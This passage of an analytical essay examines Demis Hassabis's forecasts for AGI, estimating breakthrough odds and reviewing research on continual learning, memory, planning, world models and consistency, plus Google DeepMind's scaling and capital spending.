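At an average rate of 0.5 breakthroughs a year, the expected number, m, is 1.25 over 2.5 years, the middle of his October range, and the chance of at least two is about 36 per cent. Over 7.5 years, the middle of his earlier range of five to ten, m is 3.75 and the chance is about 89 per cent. To have an 89 per cent chance within 2.5 years, researchers would have to make breakthroughs three times as fast.

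The result depends heavily on the rate of breakthroughs, and his remarks suggest several rates. At the All-In Summit he said the one or two missing breakthroughs would come over the next five or so years, and two in five years is 0.4 a year. The three historical examples he usually gives, spread over 15 years, work out to 0.2 a year. Ten breakthroughs in 15 years, the smallest total that would make his 90 per cent figure exact, is about 0.67 a year.

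| Rate per year | Where the rate comes from | At least one in 2.5 years | At least two in 2.5 years | At least two in 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | His three usual examples in 15 years | 39% | 9% | 44% |
| 0.4 | Two in the next five years | 63% | 26% | 80% |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 71% | 36% | 89% |
| 0.67 | Ten in 15 years | 81% | 50% | 96% |

If AGI needs two ideas the size of the transformer, and such ideas come as rarely as the three he names, a forecast of two to three years is very optimistic. It becomes reasonable if one idea is enough, if smaller ideas count, or if there is a good chance that AGI needs no breakthrough at all. Hassabis gave even odds on that last possibility in July 2025 and again in April 2026. If AGI does need two ideas, and they arrive at an average rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of getting both within 2.5 years is 36 per cent. Combined with his even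 odds that none are needed, the chance that the field has every idea it needs by then is 50 per cent plus half of 36, or 68 per cent.

Real discoveries don't arrive at random like this. Laboratories aim at known gaps, one success can make the next easier, and research spending has grown greatly. Building a large system around a new idea also takes time. Three years passed between the transformer and GPT-3. If a developer needed only one year to turn the last breakthrough into AGI, researchers would have 1.5 years left to find it. At 0.5 breakthroughs a year, the chance of two in that time is only 17 per cent.

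Hassabis has reason to expect faster discovery, because AI systems now help build their successors. In May 2026 he told Axios that coding agents were producing "soft self-improvement" by making engineers much more productive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded him as head of Google DeepMind, credits this self-improvement with the recent leap in the laboratory's models, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026).

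But faster engineering doesn't necessarily mean faster breakthroughs. By the distinction Hassabis drew for Fridman, today's systems are good at improving on known approaches but have not shown that they can originate new ones. They could still help people find new ideas by letting them test more candidates. But in April he described compute as the biggest bottleneck, partly because experiments need so much of it, so engineers who write code faster still have to wait for chips.

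His forecast would make more sense if he thought researchers had already found the missing ideas and only needed to prove them at scale. In May 2025 he told Kantrowitz that DeepMind had "lots of promising ideas that we're cooking up" and hoped to bring them into Gemini, but he didn't say what they were.

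## The capabilities he says are missing

In interviews, Hassabis regularly calls four abilities missing: continual learning, memory, long-term planning (which he connects with world models) and consistency. He also names invention, the subject of his Einstein test. He has not said which ideas DeepMind is working on, but researchers inside and outside Google have published work on all four. People who expect known methods to be enough have an answer to each of the four, and results since 2025 support some of these answers better than others.

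### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it retains nothing from its conversations, however large it is. Updating the parameters with a little more training whenever new information arrives tends to destroy what the model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two parameters shows why. Suppose it multiplies one input by a and another by b, then adds the results. In task A the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct answer is 1. Training sets a to 1 and leaves b at its starting value of 0, because b has no effect. In task B the inputs are 1 and 1 and the correct answer is 3. Training now raises a and b equally until they add up to 3, so a becomes 2 and b becomes 1. The model gets task B right but now answers 2 in task A. Setting a to 1 and b to 2 would have solved both tasks, but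 training missed this because the loss for task B contains no information about task A.

Developers usually avoid this by mixing old and new examples in one training run. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, objected that a system would then have to store examples from every task it had learned. Their team, which included Hassabis, drew on research in mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses strengthen and stay stronger while it learns other things. If researchers erase those synapses, the mouse loses the skill.

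The team's method, elastic weight consolidation, protects the parameters that mattered most for the old task. While the network learns task B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, and θ*_A,ᵢ is the value that parameter i had at the end of task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly small changes to that parameter affect the network's predictions on task A. The number λ sets how much weight the old task gets relative to the new one. Each parameter is pulled toward its old value as if by a spring, which is stiffer for parameters that are more important to task A.

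In the two-parameter example, b had no influence on task A, so its spring has no stiffness. The total loss is then lowest at a = 1 and b = 2, which solves both tasks. If the springs were equally stiff, with λ at 2, training would stop at a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 and get both tasks wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same problem in real networks, where protecting every parameter equally left too little freedom to learn the new task.

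They tested the method on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a different fixed pattern. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier patterns. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned many patterns in sequence and its error rose only modestly. They then trained DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, on ten games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. The program learned to play several games with elastic weight consolidation, but its total score across all ten stayed below 1 without it.

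The program still scored lower than ten separate networks would have, even though it kept a separate store of recent experience for each game and had a few parameters specific to each game. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found that their importance estimates were too confident, since the score fell even when they added noise only where the estimates predicted no effect. The formula treats each parameter separately, so it can't represent cases where two parameters can safely change as long as their sum stays the same.

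In a replication on similar digit tasks, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting, though it slightly slows learning. But Hassabis evidently doesn't think his own paper solved the problem, since a decade later he told Kantrowitz that nobody had.

Research on language models suggests that size alone doesn't prevent forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which repeated fine-tuning damaged models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Between one billion and seven billion parameters, the damage was worse in larger models. Frontier models are far larger than that, so the trend may not continue. Other researchers found that part of the damage is superficial, because the model still has the knowledge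 but no longer answers in the right way.

The survey also describes some success with known methods. One team continued pre-training models with up to 10 billion parameters on new text, mixing in a small sample of the old text and temporarily raising the learning rate. The models learned the new material and forgot almost nothing. A developer can therefore update a model every few months without a new idea. But Hassabis hopes models will learn "out in the wild" from the people who use them, and nobody can run a pre-training job after every conversation.

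### Titans and Nested Learning

Researchers at Google have tried to build the missing ability into the network itself. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine two kinds of memory. Attention, limited to a short stretch of text, serves as short-term memory. A small neural network serves as long-term memory, and its parameters keep changing while the system reads. After each new input x, the system updates the memory M in two steps:

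S_new = η × S_old − θ × ∇ℓ(M_old; x)

M_new = (1 − α) × M_old + S_new

The gradient ∇ℓ shows how far the memory would have to change to account for the new input, so it is large when the input is surprising. S carries some of that surprise forward, because the sentences after a surprising event are often worth storing too. The fraction α makes old contents fade, which leaves room for new ones. η, θ and α depend on the input. In Google's tests, the design beat other networks that compress what they read and worked on texts of more than two million tokens.

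Google's researchers published no code with the paper. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the system and got mixed results. The memory clearly helped, raising a ranking score in a test of film recommendations from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established transformer-based system scored 0.45. When they froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from new text, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place after 50 passes through the data. Their version was small and they had to fill gaps in the original description, so this is weak evidence about what Google could do with the system.

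At any size, *Titans* has a more basic limitation. The "learning to memorize at test time" in its full title refers to memory that lasts only as long as the text being processed. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related design, accepts this limit and avoids the word "training" for what the memory does, because no skill carries over once the system clears it. Titans handles very long texts with less compute, but it doesn't yet give a model lasting knowledge.

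In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. They argue that a transformer's attention takes in every new token but forgets it when the text ends, while the layers that hold the model's knowledge never change after training. They propose filling this gap with several blocks of parameters that update at different speeds, for example every thousand, ten thousand and hundred thousand tokens. If a fast block loses a fact while learning something else, a slower block may still hold it and can pass it back.

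They built a system called Hope on this principle. To test continual learning, they adapted two Llama models, with about three billion and eight billion parameters, and trained them on 15 billion more tokens. The models then had to sort short texts into categories that arrived over time, such as 77 kinds of question that customers ask a bank. Hope did better than elastic weight consolidation and the other methods in the comparison, but sorting short texts is a much narrower ability than learning "across any domain", which is how Hassabis described general intelligence to Kantrowitz.

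### The strongest results of 2026

A follow-up from Google Research and Cornell borrows from the brain more openly than almost anything since Hassabis's 2017 review, which it cites. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, alternate between a waking phase, in which the model takes in text, and a sleeping phase with two stages:

1. The system switches on some unused parameters and trains them to reproduce what the faster-changing parts have recently learned. It can then reuse the fast parts without losing their contents.
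2. The model writes its own practice material, which the researchers call dreams. The system keeps the most useful dreams, trains on them and rewards the model for dreams that improve its performance.

In one test, the model read passages from a set of reading-comprehension exercises and then answered questions about them without seeing the passages again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

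| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Model that never saw the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary further training | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

A gain of 14 to 17 points is impressive when ordinary further training achieved almost nothing, but SEAL had already made most of that gain, and the new method added two or three points. Even the best version got more than half the questions wrong, and 200 passages are very few compared with what an employee reads in a year. The sleeping model also needs new parameters as it learns, so it would keep growing.

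Another test used translation from Kalamang and Manchu, two languages absent from the models' pre-training data. A standard model that learned the languages one after the other lost most of its gains. A version of Hope with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as it had with each language alone.

Outside Google, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, had models learn 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence, without keeping the earlier examples. No single method led to good retention, but combinations did much better. On all three datasets, the best pair's gain was larger than the sum of the two methods' separate gains. The methods were all of familiar types, which suggests that the missing ability could come from combining existing ideas. AlphaGo also combined existing ideas, and Hassabis counts it as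 a breakthrough, though a supporter of scaling might not.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on the same tests and found that each one failed in some cases. Methods that rewrite the model's instructions learned quickly but overwrote earlier abilities. Methods that train a model to imitate an earlier version of itself were stable but slow to learn anything new. Reinforcement learning during use coped best with changing facts but got worse when the feedback was unreliable. The paper concluded that continual learning is several abilities, each suited to a different kind of change. If so, this one item on Hassabis's list could require as many breakthroughs as he expects for AGI as a whole.

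Richard Sutton is more optimistic about forgetting but less optimistic about language models. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method he has worked on, and thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He has a stake in both opinions because he founded a company to build agents that learn from their own experience. He and his co-founder also call synthetic data a big mistake, whereas the Google researchers' model gained most from data it had generated.

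None of these results suggests that a bigger model will start to learn continually without a change of method. They don't solve the problem either, since the published tests use small models and short sequences. A better reply for supporters of pure scaling is that a model's parameters may never need to change.

### Memory and long context windows

A developer can give a fixed model something like memory in two ways. The first is to enlarge the context window until it holds everything the model might need. The second is to surround the model with software that saves notes to a file or database, searches them later and puts the relevant ones back into the context window. Hou and colleagues describe a broad move toward the second approach. Agents now keep records between sessions, write small programs they can reuse as skills, and revise their own instructions after a failure.

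The amount of information is a problem for the first approach. An assistant that handled 100,000 tokens of email, documents and conversation a day would accumulate 36.5 million in a year, about 18 times the two million tokens in the Titans tests. If only one per cent of this mattered, 365,000 tokens would be enough. Hassabis made much the same point in an interview that 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, saying that only a small part of incoming information is valuable and that putting everything into a long context window is wasteful. When asked, he agreed that AI might need something like sleep. He said the hard part is to extract what is useful and combine it with existing knowledge without overwriting that knowledge. The text is an edited translation, so his exact words may have differed, but the view matches what he told Kantrowitz about the brain.

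Choosing the important one per cent is difficult because importance depends on what happens later. A user might mention a nut allergy in March that matters only in November, when the assistant orders food for a party. Titans stores what is surprising, which is a reasonable but imperfect rule. A string of random characters is very surprising but worthless, and a preference that the user repeats every day soon stops being surprising, though the assistant should remember it.

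Software outside the model makes the choice easier, because storage is cheap and the system can save nearly everything, then decide what is relevant when it searches. A person can also read, correct or delete the notes, and saving a new note doesn't damage an old one. For facts such as the allergy, this reply to Hassabis seems strong, because an assistant with good notes would behave as if it remembered, as long as it knew when to look.

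Notes work less well for skills. A person can't learn to play tennis by reading the rules. Some of an employee's expertise is like this, such as a sense of which customers are about to complain. A model that has seen hundreds of such cases would have to reconstruct that sense from its notes every time. The 2026 comparison of eight methods offers some support for this worry, since compressing the context made the models more efficient but did not help them learn new tasks.

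Researchers are now trying to combine the two approaches. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (October 2026) points out that some existing methods store experience outside the model and others train it into the parameters, but neither kind decides which experience belongs where. Making that decision is close to the selective memory that Hassabis describes. Evidence since 2025 favours external memory for facts, but there is much less evidence on whether an assistant could build up expertise that way over months.

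In January 2026, Google released a product of the external kind, Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's own data. Hassabis called it "first baby steps" and told Kantrowitz that he wanted something deeper than having the data in the context window. In October 2026, Tom's Guide wrote that assistants still lost track of important information in long conversations, even with larger context windows, but it gave no measurements.

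### Planning with a perfect simulator

DeepMind's best planning system is AlphaZero, which relies on something the real world does not provide. Before each move, its search uses the neural network's move probabilities and estimates of the result to explore possible continuations hundreds of times. Each time, it works down from the current position and picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

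Q is the average result so far of the continuations explored through that move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried one move 80 times, with Q at 0.50 and P at 0.6, and another move 20 times, with Q at 0.45 and P at 0.3. The first move scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.57. The second scores 0.45 + 0.3 × 10/21, or about 0.59, so the search tries it next even though its average is lower. The search therefore spends most of its time on promising moves but keeps checking neglected ones.

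All of this depends on the rules of the game, which specify the legal moves, what the board will look like after each one, and who has won at the end. Hassabis illustrated the contrast for Kantrowitz with a person who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. No set of rules lists the possible actions, nobody can calculate what the job market will look like, and the result is not a simple win or loss. People manage by planning on several timescales at once, choosing a subject, then courses for the year, then what to read this week. Hassabis said that today's systems can plan over only a single, short timescale.

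DeepMind's MuZero, described in *Nature* in 2020, partly removed the need to give the system the rules. It learned its own model of each game and searched inside that model. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and also played Atari games, where AlphaZero's method had no exact simulator to search. But MuZero practised on about 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play, with no limit on its mistakes. Many real tasks don't allow that much trial and error, since a student can't repeat a degree a million times to find out what works.

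Errors in learned models also accumulate. If a model predicted each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake made every later prediction wrong, its prediction 100 steps ahead would be right only 37 per cent of the time. Frequent replanning reduces the damage, because the planner can compare each prediction with what happened, but it doesn't help with a decision that is hard to reverse, such as which subject to study.

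### World models and Genie

Hassabis expects world models to fill this gap. He sees Veo, Google's video generator, as an early sign of one. To produce 20 seconds of realistic video, it must have learned some intuitive physics, such as how liquids pour and objects fall. A robot with a good world model could simulate many courses of action and choose the best, as AlphaZero does with moves.

Veo produces a fixed clip, while Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates each moment of a scene in response to a user's actions. A person types a description and can then walk through the resulting world at 24 frames a second. If the person turns away from a wall and back again, the paint marks on it are usually still there. The system learned from video to keep the scene consistent, without programmed rules for where objects should be, which is good evidence for what large-scale training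 can do.

DeepMind acknowledged that Genie 3 could keep a world going for only a few minutes and remember what it had shown for about a minute. It also said that users could move around but had few ways to act on objects, and that the system struggled when several independent characters interacted. Project Genie, which Google opened to some American subscribers in January 2026, limited each world to 60 seconds, and Google warned that the worlds did not always obey real physics. A few minutes is a tiny fraction of the time that long-term planning requires, such as the roughly two million minutes in four years of university.

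A world that looks right may also be physically wrong. A generated glass can shatter convincingly even if the system hasn't accurately modelled how hard it hit the floor. Hassabis said in the interview on 新浪网 that DeepMind was building physics tests for its models, with marble runs, falling objects and gravity. The unsigned commentary there rightly adds that motion can look plausible even if the system can't reliably work out causes and effects. DeepMind has already put Genie to a more modest use as a training ground. Its agent SIMA pursued goals inside worlds generated by Genie 3, where its mistakes did no real damage.

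Supporters of scaling can reply that these systems are large neural networks whose skill grew with more data, as Hassabis says of Gemini's understanding of video. On this view, a better world model is the next stage of scaling. They can also argue that a language model doesn't need a separate simulator, since its training data includes a great many descriptions of what happens when people do things. An agent that writes software can run its program, see the error and try again, so it doesn't have to simulate the result itself.

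The success of agents since 2025 supports the second reply for work on a computer, where attempts are quick and usually reversible. Hassabis seems to have accepted part of that reply, because Tom's Guide partly attributes his shorter AGI forecast to progress in agents. Neither reply has much support yet in robotics or in plans that last for years. Genie 3 gives the first reply some support, but its ability to remember a scene for a minute doesn't show that more of the same training would let it remember for a year.

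### Hybrid systems

DeepMind itself has combined learned models with something more reliable. AlphaProof, its mathematics system, uses Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. These checks give AlphaProof reliable feedback, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. A language model translated problems in ordinary language into millions of formal statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days to find some of the solutions.

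AlphaProof also did a little of the learning that Hassabis says is missing. When stuck on a problem, it generated variations, trained on them and returned to the original. It changed its own parameters to solve one task, which ordinary language models don't do.

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's evolutionary system, replaces the proof checker with a program that scores each candidate solution. In May 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method for that case, from 1969. DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. It works only where a program can score the answer, so it could help a student plan a timetable but not choose a career.

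These systems are good evidence for Hassabis's claim that foundation models gain from being combined with search. The evidence that they need a separate search system is weaker, and it weakened further in July 2025, when a version of Gemini with Deep Think scored 35 points at the next Olympiad, enough for gold. It worked in ordinary language, without a proof checker, and finished within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit. In one year, a more general system trained with reinforcement learning had overtaken the specialised hybrid, much as Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* would predict. Deep Think's parallel lines of reasoning are still a kind of search, but the model does the searching and evaluation itself.

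Hassabis still sees the AlphaZero pattern as the likely route to AGI. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the Davos podcast, he said the "AGI moment" would come when a system had mastered human knowledge and could then explore beyond it, as AlphaZero did in Go. Such a system might find new batteries or superconductors. He expected that it might have to help invent the techniques for this. AlphaZero could teach itself because the rules of the game always determined who had won. A system looking for superconductors would need an accurate simulator of materials or a laboratory, so his plan again raises the problem of world models.

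### Uneven ability

Unlike the other items on his list, consistency isn't a separate skill. In a January 2025 interview, Hassabis said that models were very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others, and that an AGI should be robust across all cognitive tasks. His usual example is mathematics, where models win Olympiad medals but make mistakes on school-level questions worded in a certain way. He has also said that general models play chess badly, which is striking given that his company built AlphaZero.

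Researchers at Apple tested this weakness in 2024 by adding an irrelevant remark to simple arithmetic problems. In one, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Across the whole set, such remarks cut one small model's accuracy by about 65 percentage points, and that of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by about 17. Both models are old, and the size of their errors does not show how models in 2026 would do. But the comparison suggests that existing methods, in this case more thinking before answering, can remove much of the unevenness without a new architecture.

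A transformer receives text as tokens, so it may not have access to the individual letters of a word it is asked to spell or count. Hassabis has given this as one explanation for elementary mistakes. Developers can fix the problem by letting the model run a few lines of code to count the letters, which is a minor change rather than a breakthrough.

Whether known methods can fix the rest depends on whether a model's mistakes are random or systematic. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its attempts are independent. If it tries five times and gives the most common answer, it will be right at least 99 per cent of the time, so more compute makes it more reliable. But if the model misreads the question in the same way every time, a hundred attempts will produce the same wrong answer. The kiwi error looks systematic, since the remark misleads the model on each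 attempt, although a model that checks its own reasoning may catch the mistake.

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. An agent that makes an unrecoverable mistake in 1% of steps would finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would raise that to about 90%. A model that answers nearly every single question correctly could therefore still be too unreliable to work alone for a day.

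By 2026, AI systems had progressed from winning Olympiad medals to solving research problems in mathematics. Hassabis still included consistency in the unsolved problems he listed for Y Combinator in April, and in October Tom's Guide still described models that write sophisticated code but make basic logical mistakes. These continued complaints are weak evidence against scaling, because people notice a foolish error more when everything around it is excellent, and nobody counts the elementary questions that models now get right. Proper evidence would be a record of models' worst results over time, showing whether their weakest abilities improve as fast as their strongest. If they do, consistency could be solved without a breakthrough.

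## Why Google DeepMind scales Gemini all the same

Hassabis thinks AGI will probably need new ideas, yet until August 2026 he ran one of the most expensive scaling programmes in the world. Alphabet expects to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion on buildings, servers and other long-lasting assets in 2026, about six times as much as in 2023. Critics can fairly ask why he took part in this if he doubted that scaling was enough.

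### Language models before ChatGPT

DeepMind worked on large language models before the public took an interest in them. It announced Gopher in December 2021 and Chinchilla, a smaller model that outperformed it, a few months later. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot built on Chinchilla that could search the web for evidence and was trained partly on people's ratings of its answers. DeepMind did not release any of the three to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the Sparrow announcement.

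DeepMind has not published how much of its budget went to these models, but Hassabis described what he had planned for the laboratory in a February 2024 podcast, Patel's *Demis Hassabis — Scaling, superhuman AIs, AlphaZero atop LLMs, AlphaFold*. He said that if chatbots hadn't become so popular, DeepMind would have produced more specialised systems like AlphaFold, and the public might have noticed AI only some years later, when useful assistants arrived.

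He gave a fuller account in December 2025, in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, a transcript of DeepMind's own podcast. His original plan was to move towards AGI in small steps inside the laboratory, study the safety of each step, and release tools for science and medicine along the way. The field took another route, and he thought its commercial success had brought in far more money but had also set off a race that made rigorous science harder.

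This is his recollection, but it fits what DeepMind released in those years. DeepMind pursued language models as one of several lines of research, and its best-known results came from games and protein structures.

### The merger and the Gemini models

Google Brain also had language models, so the company was dividing its computing power between competing projects. According to Reuters, ChatGPT caught Google off guard, and chief executive Sundar Pichai responded by merging Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023. Hassabis ran the merged laboratory, and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became its chief scientist. On the 20VC podcast in April 2026, Hassabis said the merger let Google combine its resources and build the biggest models, instead of having two or three versions around the company (transcript on Versolexis). The name Gemini, Latin for "twins", refers to the two laboratories.

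Google trained the first Gemini on images, sound and video as well as text, so it was more than an enlarged version of an older model. Semafor's *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize* describes this as a bet that reasoning would come from such mixed data, and says it meant a slower start. Hassabis told Patel that such a system is harder to train at first, but that learning about video can improve its language.

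| Year | Gemini models | Alphabet's capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gemini 1 (December) | about $32 billion |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 (February), Gemini 2 (December) | about $53 billion |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 (March), Gemini 3 (November) | about $91 billion |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.6 and 3.7; Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon (autumn) | $195–205 billion expected |

Google has not published how much compute it used to train these models. The best public clue comes from Hassabis, who told Patel that Gemini 1 used about as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 was rumoured to have used, or slightly more. He added that he didn't know exactly how much GPT-4 had used.

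He also said that a lab should probably attempt at most a tenfold increase in compute between generations. Three tenfold increases would have given Gemini 4 a thousand times the compute of Gemini 1. Alphabet's yearly spending rose only about sixfold over the same period, so chips would have had to become well over a hundred times cheaper per operation, or training would have had to take a much larger share of the spending. Google's actual increases were probably much smaller than tenfold.

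### What the money buys

Alphabet began 2026 expecting to spend $175–185 billion and raised that plan twice during the year. In April it added $5 billion to include investment tied to Intersect, an energy and data-centre developer it had bought, according to MarketBeat. In July it raised the range to $195–205 billion, so the figure of about $205 billion in many press reports is the top of the range. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet would have to spend another $63–73 billion in the last quarter to meet the plan.

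Much of this money is not for training the next Gemini. About 60 per cent goes on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts in February that most of the money was for AI computing, both for Google DeepMind and for Google's cloud customers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In March she put the cloud business's share of Alphabet's computing power for machine learning at about half or just over half, according to Alphabet's *Anat Ashkenazi Morgan Stanley Transcript* (2026). If the money divides the same way as the computing power, less than $100 billion of the 2026 total is for Google's own use. That sum also has to cover Search, advertising, the Waymo robotaxis and running Gemini for its users.

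Running a model can easily take more compute than training it. Google's interfaces for outside developers were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. By the rule of six, running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so the totals are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. At Google's rate, that would take a little over two hours for a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, and nine days for one trained on a hundred times more text. Google spreads the traffic over several models, and the rule is only approximate, but the compute needed to run Gemini clearly doesn't stay small for long.

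Hassabis made the same point when Kantrowitz asked him in May 2025 whether the world would end up covered in data centres. He said Google needed many more of them to serve everybody who wanted to use the models and to let the models think for longer about difficult and valuable tasks. Reasoning models add to the demand for computing because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer.

### His reasons for scaling

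Hassabis set out most of his case for scaling in the 2024 interview with Patel and has repeated it since. It rests on four premises:

1. AGI will need a large model that predicts the world accurately, whatever else it needs.
2. Nobody knows whether scaling will stop working, so somebody has to test it.
3. Larger models still improve enough to justify their cost.
4. Researchers have to test new ideas on large models, so invention needs compute too.

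Hassabis told Patel that large models were clearly necessary for AGI but probably insufficient, because a system would also need planning and search. Scaling helps because a better model needs less search. He said AlphaZero examines far fewer positions than a traditional chess program, and a grandmaster looks at only a few hundred before a move. On this view, improving the model also reduces the computation a future planning method would need.

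He qualified the word "necessary" in the same interview, however. In theory, he said, a system could learn everything from scratch as AlphaZero did, and some of his colleagues were working on that. But he thought it made no sense to ignore the knowledge already on the web, and that using it was by far the quickest route. His premise is therefore about speed, which is reason enough for a laboratory competing with others to build large models.

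The second premise is that scaling is an experiment. On whether scaling would hit a "brick wall", Hassabis said "we should just test it". He also explained that a laboratory can't skip straight to an enormous model, because engineers have to adjust the settings of the training process, such as how fast the model learns, at each new size. Scaling laws may fail if engineers extrapolate them too far, and a model's scores on tests of mathematics or general knowledge don't always follow its loss. Engineers therefore need measurements from each generation to build the next one. This is a strong argument for continuous scaling, because a laboratory that paused to wait for a breakthrough might not know how to use it at full size when it came.

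The evidence for the third premise is weaker. According to Versolexis, Hassabis said in December 2025 that returns lay between exponential growth and a complete halt, and that the gains from Gemini 3 were "well worth the investment". He gave no figures for the gains or the cost. He also said that models could generate almost unlimited practice material in coding and mathematics, where a program can verify the answers. This addresses the fear of running out of data only for subjects where answers can be checked that way.

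His fourth premise best reconciles his claim with Google's spending. He told Patel that an invention is useful only if it works at scale, and that some ideas fail in small tests but succeed in large ones. He considered those ideas more valuable, presumably because laboratories with less compute would discard them.

The scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose that ordinary training gives a loss of C^−0.05, where C is the compute in some suitable unit, and that a new method gives 1.2 × C^−0.06. The new method's loss is 20 per cent higher at C = 1 but falls faster as compute grows.

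| Compute | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million units | 0.501 | 0.524 |
| 10 billion units | 0.316 | 0.301 |

A researcher who tested only at a million units would reject the new method. It matches ordinary training at about 83 million units, and at 10 billion it does as well as ordinary training would with 2.6 times the compute. A laboratory looking for this kind of breakthrough has to run large experiments, and most of them will fail.

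### Half of the effort

Hassabis often describes the laboratory's work as half scaling and half innovation. He said so to Patel in February 2024 and, in nearly the same words, on DeepMind's podcast in December 2025. The two recordings leave little doubt that he means it, but we can infer little about budgets from the figure. Both times he offered it as a way to think about the effort, and he did not say whether he was dividing staff, money or computing power.

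The halves also overlap, since he counts the innovation that goes into making models bigger as part of scaling. His figure is probably a policy that neither activity should crowd out the other, because a measured split would be unlikely to stay the same for 22 months while Alphabet's spending grew very quickly. The figure is unrelated to the even odds he gave on whether AI still needs a breakthrough.

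### What the spending reveals about belief

A laboratory can spend billions on larger models without believing that they will lead to AGI, so its spending need not contradict what its leader tells interviewers. Economists often infer what people believe from how they spend their money, but a simple example shows where that inference fails.

A hypothetical laboratory values reaching AGI at 1,000 units. Scaling costs 100, and a research programme for new ideas costs another 100. If scaling known methods is not enough, research has a 40 per cent chance of finding what is missing. AGI needs a large model, so research alone cannot produce it. The table gives the expected gain after costs, depending on how likely the laboratory thinks it is that scaling is enough.

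| Programme | Certain that scaling is not enough | Even odds | Certain that scaling is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaling only | −100 | 400 | 900 |
| Research only | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Both | 200 | 500 | 800 |

If the odds are even, scaling alone has an expected value of 500, or 400 after costs. Adding research raises the chance of success to 70 per cent, because research would succeed in 40 per cent of the cases where scaling alone fails. That raises the expected value to 700, or 500 after costs, so the laboratory should do both.

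Google DeepMind should scale in all three columns, even if it is certain that scaling is not enough. Its beliefs affect only whether it should also pay for research. With these numbers, research is worth its cost as long as the laboratory puts the chance that scaling is enough below 75 per cent. A critic who wants to show that the laboratory's actions contradict Hassabis's claim should therefore look for neglect of new ideas, but Google does not publish the figures needed to check this.

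The result depends on the assumption that AGI needs a large model, which LeCun would reject. If research could succeed without scaling, a laboratory that was certain scaling was not enough should stop scaling, because it would gain 300 from research alone and only 200 from doing both. A laboratory that gave scaling even odds of being enough should still do both, because research alone would gain it only 100. Hassabis's position therefore justifies some scaling even if he is wrong about foundation models.

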